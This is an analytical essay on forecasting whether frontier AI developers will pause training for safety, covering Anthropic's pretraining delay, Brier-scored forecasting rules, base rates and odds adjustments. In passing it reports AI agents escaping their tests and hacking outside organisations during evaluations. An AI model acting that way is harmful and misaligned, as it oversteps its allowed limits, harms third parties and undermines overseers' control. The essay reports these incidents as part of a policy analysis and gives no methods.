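Google must have trained these models well before Anthropic announced its delay, so their release shows only that Google wasn't already holding back, not how it reacted to Anthropic's restraint. Google's releases in the spring of 2027 will be better evidence of whether it slows down or speeds up when a rival waits.

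OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and asked every frontier developer to promise not to build superintelligence if that meant losing control of it. Tech Trenches points out that they named no threshold, timeline or enforcement body. The essay commits OpenAI to very little, but it is consistent with the race models' prediction that developers who fear the danger will ask for a common rule.

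### The prospectus and the essay

The delay was already public when Amodei announced it. Tech Trenches found it among the risks to investors in Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October. The company wrote that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | More than a month | At least six weeks, and longer if necessary |
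| Reason | Protecting the weights from theft | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |
| How it presents the delay | A risk to sales and to Anthropic's lead | A higher standard of safety |
| Slowing down alone | Evaluators only; the rest must cover the whole industry (thezvi's reading) | A delay and a 14-day wait, but a full pause is "infeasible and undesirable" |
| AI that builds AI | Necessary to keep up with rivals (thezvi's reading) | Congress should limit its speed |

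The first two rows differ only slightly. Anthropic may have raised its standards in November, or Amodei may have mentioned alignment because his readers care about it more than investors do.

The race models suggest that a company can want both of the things in the last row, although they seem to conflict. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business depends on "closing the loop", or using its models to build their successors, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Five weeks later, Amodei asked Congress to slow this loop down.

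In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley illustrates the reasoning with rough numbers. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if they build it first and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If they stop alone, they lower the chance by up to 20 points, so they will ask everyone to slow down but keep developing AI until everyone does.

This explains why Anthropic won't stop, but it doesn't fully explain a six-week delay, which also helps rivals. CBS News reports another possible reason: Anthropic warned in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. If the safeguards weren't ready in November, security work may have been the main constraint and competition the second.

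### The sceptics' case

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Amodei has not said that anyone checks the 14-day rule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway.

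The best evidence that the delay is real is that Anthropic described it in its prospectus, which shareholders can sue over. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that the company did move something. Another commenter argued that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably reveal it. Outside evaluators could also check. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and thezvi says that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised. For now, it is fairly certain that there is a delay, but the only source for its length is Anthropic.

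The sceptics also point out that Anthropic's products arrived on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the stock market listing. These releases are a good reason not to call the delay a general slowdown, but they don't show that it was fake, because Anthropic had already trained those models. A delay in pretraining would affect products in 2027.

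The second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Tech Trenches lists several earlier warnings that fell close to a product launch or a financing event, but acknowledges that it can't prove the timing was deliberate.

The pattern is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had so many launches and financing events. Of the 91 days from September to November, 70 fall within 11 days of at least one of just four such events: Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the prospectus on 26 October, the two models on 9 November and the listing. An essay published on a random day in that period would have had a 77 percent chance of looking suspiciously timed.

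Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the second essay, which gives no support to the idea that investors punish a developer for waiting. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay either, because they had known about it since October and index funds had to buy the stock that day.

A leaked draft law is better evidence for the sceptics. In October Politico reported on a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change that part, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in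 most areas. The draft is a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic will lobby for.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that rules like Amodei's would let established companies shut out newcomers. This is Stigler's explanation again. It fits mandatory audits better than it fits a waiting period, which would slow the leading developers' own research.

### Scoring three rules

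The scoring below is a retrospective exercise. It applies three simple forecasting rules to 12 decisions from 2025 and 2026, all with known outcomes.

- Constraints only: 90 percent for whichever action protects the developer's sales and its position against rivals.
- Statements only: 90 percent for what the developer had said or clearly implied it would do, and 50 percent if it had said nothing specific.
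- Both: the average of the two.

The figures are the chance, in percent, that each rule would have given to the event.

| Event | Constraints | Statements | Both | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons pledge, February 2025 | 90 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Meta signs the EU's Code of Practice, July 2025 | 90 | 10 | 50 | No |
| OpenAI decides to test advertising in ChatGPT, January 2026 | 90 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
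| Anthropic keeps its unconditional promise to pause, February 2026 | 10 | 90 | 50 | No |
| Anthropic accepts the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | 90 | 10 | 50 | No |
| Anthropic holds Mythos back for three months or more | 10 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks or more, August 2026 | 10 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Anthropic pauses some training for two weeks or more, August 2026 | 10 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
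| Anthropic releases a new model within a month of the September essay | 90 | 90 | 90 | Yes |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 | 90 | 90 | 90 | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by two weeks or more, autumn 2026 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Google releases a new frontier model, mid-October to November 2026 | 90 | 50 | 70 | Yes |

Some of the entries need explaining. Meta's open hostility to the Code counts as a statement that it wouldn't sign. Amodei's September essay counts as a statement that Anthropic would carry on as usual, because he made everything in it except the use of outside evaluators conditional on what other companies did.

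The Brier score of a probability forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. The constraints rule was right five times and wrong seven times, so its average score is (5 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81)/12 = 0.48. The average is 0.42 for statements and 0.37 for constraints and statements together.

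All three rules did worse than 0.25, the score a forecaster would get by saying 50 percent every time. The rules were too confident, and the constraints rule's overconfidence followed a pattern. It correctly predicted that Google and Anthropic would drop burdensome promises, that OpenAI would turn to advertising, and that Anthropic and Google would keep releasing models. It missed both refusals, one by Meta and one by Anthropic, and all five cases in which a developer paused, waited or withheld a model.

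A more careful use of constraints would have avoided many of these errors. Nearly all of these decisions belonged to companies with enough money to survive either choice, so constraints alone didn't justify a forecast of 90 percent. A forecaster who recognized this would have answered close to 50 percent in most rows and scored about 0.25. That is better than any of the three rules, but forecasts so close to 50 percent aren't much use.

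### Why the scores prove little

The ranking depends on what counts as slowing down. If the table counted only delays of three months or more for the two August pauses and the pretraining delay, and pretraining starts in January as planned, those three outcomes would change from yes to no. Constraints would then score 0.28, statements 0.36 and both together 0.24. The strong claim fails if it means that no developer will pause for two weeks, but it does much better if it means that none will wait long enough to drop out of the leading group.

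The choice of cases matters just as much. Like news stories, the table is mostly about surprises. If we added 12 routine decisions, such as ordinary product launches, that every rule had predicted at 90 percent, the scores would fall to 0.24, 0.22 and 0.19, and all three rules would do better than always forecasting 50 percent.

The table also contains fewer than 12 independent tests. Anthropic made six of the decisions and OpenAI three. The two August pauses followed similar failures at almost the same time, and OpenAI withheld its model for a closely related reason. If the agents had stayed inside their tests that summer, several rows might all have turned out differently.

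Part of the advantage of using both kinds of evidence comes from averaging the forecasts, and would exist even if the two rules had nothing to do with AI. Because the Brier score squares errors, the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the average of their scores. For example, if one rule gives a probability of 90 percent and the other gives 10 percent, their average of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, while the two rules score 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41.

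Hindsight is harder to correct for. Whoever fills in such a table already knows that Anthropic refused the Pentagon and that Google dropped its pledge, and this knowledge can affect which statements they judge clear and which constraints they judge tight. Fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent leave less room for adjustment, but someone still has to decide which action a constraint favours.

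An analyst can also go wrong by inventing a constraint after the fact. Anthropic was short of compute in the autumn of 2026 and expected the last of its SpaceXAI capacity in December, so an analyst could now claim that it put off pretraining until January because it would have enough chips by then. Nothing in Anthropic's account supports this. If pretraining had started in November, the same analyst could have attributed that to competition, so this kind of explanation could not have predicted the start date.

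A fairer test is still undecided in early December. Amodei has said that the delay will last longer if the safeguards aren't ready in January, and Google and OpenAI have strong reasons to keep releasing models in the meantime. A forecaster who thinks competition determines what developers do should now give a further delay of two months a very low probability. If Anthropic waits until March while its rivals move ahead, the forecaster shouldn't add a new constraint afterwards to explain the delay.

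## Turning the analysis into a probability

Anthropic's January date tests only one company. Its American rivals face the same competition, so a forecaster in early December 2026 might also ask whether OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI will announce, between December 2026 and March 2027, a delay of at least 30 days to a frontier training run for safety or security reasons. OpenAI paused training twice between July and September but soon resumed most of it. No similar pause at Google, Meta or xAI is publicly known.

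To turn the analysis into a probability, the forecaster defines exactly what counts as the event, works out how often such events have happened recently, and adjusts for what has changed since.

### Writing the rule first

She should fix the definition before counting anything, because she could easily choose one that suits her existing view. For this forecast, the answer is yes if, between 1 December and 31 March, one of the four companies publicly says that it has postponed or interrupted, or will postpone or interrupt, the training of a model at or near the frontier for at least 30 days in a row. The company must give safety or security as a main reason.

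The date a company announces a delay determines whether it counts, and companies often report such things late. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and that Google disclosed it in September after a newspaper asked. A November delay that a company first reveals in February counts, but a March delay that it first reveals in April doesn't. If a company announces an open-ended pause by 31 March, the forecaster waits until 30 April to see whether it lasts 30 days.

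| Doubtful case | Does it count? | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| A company delays the release of a trained model | No | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| It holds back only small experimental runs | No | Runs that OpenAI was still holding back on 1 September |
| It says "several weeks" and gives no dates | No, unless it later gives dates that show 30 days | Anthropic's August pause |
| It waits before using a new model for research | No, unless this postpones a particular run | Anthropic's 14-day rule |
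| It was also short of chips | Yes, if it names safety or security as a main reason | None |
| A newspaper reports a delay that the company won't confirm | No | None |
| A government orders the delay | Yes, once the company announces it | None |

The hardest case is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described this run as still on hold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the day the run restarted. Neither post gives the date the hold began. It lasted 38 days if it began on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but 21 days if it began on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Because OpenAI published nothing that shows the hold lasted 30 days, it doesn't count, and a hold announced just as vaguely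 in February wouldn't either.

The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Under this rule, the four developers therefore had no qualifying delays between July and November.

### A starting rate

Four developers over five months make 20 developer-months. The period from December to March adds another 16. If n is the number of qualifying delays in the first period, then:

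rate = (n + 0.5) / 20

probability = 1 − exp(−rate × 16)

The extra half event keeps the forecast above zero when there are no past delays. If delays occur independently at a steady rate, exp(−rate × 16) is the chance of no delay in 16 developer-months, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. With no past delays, the rate is 0.025 per developer-month, the expected number of delays is 0.4, and the probability of at least one is 33 percent.

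This calculation treats the rate as known, but it is uncertain. Twenty developer-months could easily pass without a delay if the true rate were almost zero or twice 0.025. Averaging over the plausible rates gives a slightly different formula, 1 − (20/36)^(n + 0.5), and less extreme probabilities.

| What counts as a delay | Delays, July to November | Simple formula (%) | With an uncertain rate (%) |
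|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops for 30 days or more, and the company's statements show it | 0 | 33 | 25 |
| The same, but including the hold on OpenAI's largest run | 1 | 70 | 59 |
| Training stops for 10 days or more (the August pause and the hold count as one) | 2 | 86 | 77 |
| Any safety delay to training or release | At least 3 | At least 94 | At least 87 |

Changing the definition of a pause changes the probability from 33 to 86 percent. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about OpenAI and still disagree about whether a pause is likely, because they define it differently. The choice of companies has a similar effect. If the question included Anthropic, its pretraining delay would count as one event in 25 developer-months, and the simple formula would give 70 percent for the next 20 developer-months.

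### Delays that come in bunches

The formulas assume that one delay doesn't make another more likely, which is clearly false here. According to KTVU's list of incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed within about two months that their models had hacked other organisations. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs and announced them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, which probably prompted the review. A new kind of failure at one company can therefore lead several companies to pause at about the same time.

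Bunching lowers the chance of at least one delay if the average number stays the same. Suppose delays always come in pairs. If we expect 0.4 delays, we expect 0.2 pairs, and the chance of at least one delay is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18 percent instead of 33. If we expect two delays, the chance falls from 86 to 63 percent. A forecaster who thought another bunch had just begun would instead raise her estimate.

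July is also a convenient month to start counting from, because the trouble became public then. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. If none of the four had a qualifying delay for any reason since January 2025, the record covers 92 developer-months and both formulas give about 8 percent. Models able to break out of a test are new, so the 2025 record seems to be weak evidence of how companies respond to them. That favors the short period, but using it leaves very little data. We start from 25 percent, which allows for an uncertain rate but not for bunching, and treat the near miss in August as a reason not to go lower.

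### Adjusting the odds

Percentages are awkward to adjust, because adding 10 points means much more at 2 percent than at 50. Forecasters often use odds instead, the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A probability of 25 percent is odds of one to three. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster estimates how many times more likely it would be if a long delay were coming than if it weren't, and multiplies the odds by that number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so she can write each adjustment as a number to add or subtract and easily see which ones matter.

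Anything that was equally true from July to November is already part of the starting rate, so she shouldn't adjust for it again. The multipliers below are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Factor | Multiply the odds by | Add to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' position | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Cash | 1.0 | 0 |
| Pending law | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Exit costs | 1.0 | 0 |
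| Recent statements | 1.5 | +0.4 |
| All five | 1.32 | +0.3 |

**Rivals' position.** The leading companies are close together after Google's run of Gemini 4 models and OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 on 17 November. In the race models, a company loses more by waiting a month when its rivals are close. Anthropic's delay gives its rivals some room, but they could use it either to wait or to get ahead. We lower the odds a little.

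A month's delay wouldn't bankrupt any of the four companies. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shortness of Anthropic's 14-day wait partly to investors who want new models quickly. Investors wanted that in July too, so cash constraints don't change the odds.

Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. A Congress that first meets in January is very unlikely to have a law in force by March. While legislators are writing one, a developer might hold back a run to look responsible, though it might equally wait to find out what the law will require.

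**Exit costs.** A delay is the least damaging way to leave the race, because the company can come back, but it still does harm. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A shortage of chips may reduce the cost of a training pause, since the company can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was short enough of chips in September to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. But these costs and savings all date from the months used to calculate the starting rate, so it already reflects them, and the line for rivals already covers the danger of falling behind.

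On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and stay below it until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Two days later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cited an Axios report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to stop training more advanced versions. In a later essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and ask for shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

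None of this commits OpenAI to a delay, and similar talk in September was a poor guide to what followed. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI did begin a pause nine days later, but it did so in response to an escape and without involving rivals. Still, OpenAI seems more likely to hold back a large run now that its chief scientist wants a limit, so we multiply the odds by 1.5.

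The two essays and the Axios report are all about the same worry, that the next models are harder to control. A forecaster who counted them as three separate pieces of evidence would multiply by 1.5 three times and get 50 percent.

Counting them once, she gets odds of 0.34 × 1.32, or 0.45, which is a probability of 31 percent. She can check this by guessing a probability for each company. If OpenAI has a 22 percent chance of announcing such a delay and the other three have 4 percent each, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.78 × 0.96³, also 31 percent. Google and Meta both disclosed hacks by their models without announcing a training pause, so giving OpenAI most of the probability looks reasonable.

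### How wide the range is

With the same adjustments, using the 92-month record would give 10 percent, and counting the August hold would give 65. Both estimates are defensible, but each depends heavily on one choice. We put the probability at about 30 percent, with a range of 15 to 50. The range reflects how much careful people could disagree given the evidence as of early December.

### What should change the number

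The forecast should fall as the period runs out without a delay. The chance of no delay in four months is 0.69, so the chance of a delay in the remaining fraction f of the period is 1 − 0.69^f. That gives 24 percent at the end of December, 17 percent at the end of January and 9 percent at the end of February. OpenAI took 22 days to reveal that its September pause had ended, so two weeks without news is only weak evidence that nothing has happened.

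Some news should also change the odds. The multiplier for each kind of news is a judgement too, but writing it down beforehand makes it harder to overreact when the news arrives.

| News | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|
| Leading developers agree on a common capability limit | 2 |
| A developer reports another escape by its agents | 1.5 |
| OpenAI publishes a perplexity figure for a new model near the range Pachocki named | 1.3 |
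| Anthropic extends its own delay beyond January | 1.2 |
| OpenAI or Google says that its next large run has started | 0.7 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI has begun publishing its models' progress on it. On the logarithmic version, where lower is better, GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Pachocki expects new capabilities could appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones and isn't proposing that range as the limit.

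Suppose that January passes without a delay and the forecast is 17 percent, or odds of 0.20. If a developer then reports an escape, multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 0.30, or 23 percent. Another essay by Altman that repeats the last one should leave the forecast unchanged.

An open-ended pause calls for a different calculation, because only its length is left to predict. OpenAI's record consists of the two-week pause, the 11-day pause and the hold of uncertain length, so at most one of the three lasted 30 days. Adding half a success and half a failure to allow for the small sample gives a 12.5 percent chance of reaching 30 days if the hold fell short of that, and 37.5 percent if it didn't. The forecaster should put the chance at about one in four on the day OpenAI announces the pause, and raise it quickly if the third week passes without a restart.

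### Bargaining models

A forecaster could model the argument inside the company instead of counting past delays. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the co-author of the AGI race model) developed the best-known method for this. Experts list the people and groups who can influence a decision and estimate what each one wants, how much power it has and how much it cares. A computer then simulates rounds in which those people and groups challenge and persuade each other.

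A simple version takes the average of what they want, weighted by power times interest. Suppose OpenAI is deciding how long to hold a run (the figures are illustrative):

| Group | Days it wants | Power | Interest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 60 | 30 | 0.9 | 27 |
| Product executives | 0 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Investors | 10 | 60 | 0.3 | 18 |

The weighted average is (27 × 60 + 30 × 0 + 18 × 10)/75, or 24 days, so the model predicts a pause shorter than 30 days. If the researchers' power were 50 instead of 30, the average would be 31 days, and experts would struggle to estimate anyone's power precisely enough to distinguish 30 from 50.

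Stanley Feder of the CIA reported in *Factions and Policon* (1995) that Bueno de Mesquita's model was right about 90 percent of the time, a figure Bueno de Mesquita has often cited. Feder found about the same accuracy for the agency's traditional analysis, but the model predicted specific outcomes where analysts had been vague, and it hit what he called the bull's-eye about twice as often.

Critics object that outsiders can't check most of these forecasts, because they were made for governments and private clients, and that nobody can tell how much of the success is due to the experts who supplied the inputs. Researchers who wanted to test the method independently had to reconstruct it from incomplete descriptions. *The European Union Decides* (2006), by Robert Thomson and colleagues, compared many bargaining models on disputed points in European laws and found that simple averages of this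 kind did at least as well as most of the elaborate models.

Bargaining models help most when the groups are known, their positions are public and the result can be a compromise, as with the wording of an EU rule. They are less useful for a company's private decision, although listing the groups involved can reveal one the forecaster had forgotten.

### Role-play

In a 2002 study, Kesten Green tested whether people can predict the outcome of a conflict by acting it out. He gave disguised descriptions of six real conflicts to 21 game theorists, to students who judged what would happen, and to groups of students who each played one of the parties. The role-players' decisions matched the real one 64 percent of the time. The game theorists were right 37 percent of the time, and the students who used their own judgement were right 28 percent of the time, about as often as they would have been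 by guessing.

Green and Scott Armstrong later compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight conflicts, and found that experience didn't help much either. In a 2011 study they asked people to think through each party's position alone. Novices were right 33 percent of the time and experts 31 percent, against 60 percent when groups played the roles. A forecaster who imagines alone what Altman would do is using the less accurate method, and lacks the pressure of someone answering back, which people seem to need.

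The evidence comes from fewer than ten conflicts, and the same researchers chose the conflicts and ran most of the experiments. Participants picked from a short list of possible decisions, so they didn't have to work out the options themselves.

To predict how OpenAI would respond to its next containment failure, a forecaster could ask four people to play its heads of research, security, product and finance, give them an hour, and see whether they stop the large run and for how long. She would need many groups, because if three out of ten chose a pause of 30 days or more, the true share could still be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Role-play is most useful when a few parties have to respond to each other and similar cases are rare.

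### War games about AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which players run AI companies and governments over several imagined years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. Racing tended to destabilise the games. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and sudden crises changed the course of games. The AI Futures Project also ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing its scenario *AI 2027*.

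Unlike Green's experiments, these games are about events that haven't happened, so their results can't be compared with real outcomes. The facilitators decide how fast AI improves and what an accident does, so the share of games that end in a pause partly reflects their assumptions and shouldn't be used as a probability in a forecast. The games are more useful for finding moves that a forecaster left off her list. If one of them had featured a company whose agents attacked a stranger during a test, its players would have had to decide what to do about training before OpenAI did.

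### Forecasting markets

In a forecasting market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30 percent. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets that Google, Ford and a third company ran for their own employees. The markets forecast better than the companies' experts, with squared errors up to 25 percent lower. But traders at Google and Ford were too optimistic about their own companies, which matters when forecasting whether a project will be late.

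Asking people for probabilities can work as well as a market. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) had more than 2,400 participants forecast 261 geopolitical events, some by trading and some by stating probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. The average became more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for excessive caution.

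A prediction market is most useful when many people each know part of the answer. Dozens of OpenAI's employees probably know whether a large run is on schedule, which outsiders can't infer from any model of competition. But employees may not be allowed to trade on that knowledge, and a public market on this question might have so few traders that one confident person could set the price. The market's resolution rule might also differ from the one above. If the market counted an 11-day pause, a price of 80 cents would be consistent with a forecast of 30 percent under the rule above.

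### Judging someone else's forecast

A reader who meets a confident prediction about an AI developer can ask:

- Does it name a company, an action and a date, so that two people who disagree now would have to agree afterwards on whether it came true?
- Which past cases supply the starting rate, and what happens to the number if the period is twice as long?
- How many of those cases had the same cause?
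- Which constraint is supposed to bind, and what would the company do if it were looser?
- Did the forecaster consider the actions in between, such as a 20-day pause or a release to a few customers?
- Does the same fact appear more than once, perhaps as a statement, a news report and a sign of public pressure?
- Would the company have said the same thing if it planned to do the opposite?
- What news would change the number, and did the forecaster say so in advance?
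- How have her earlier forecasts scored, including the dull ones, and would she have done better by always giving the base rate?
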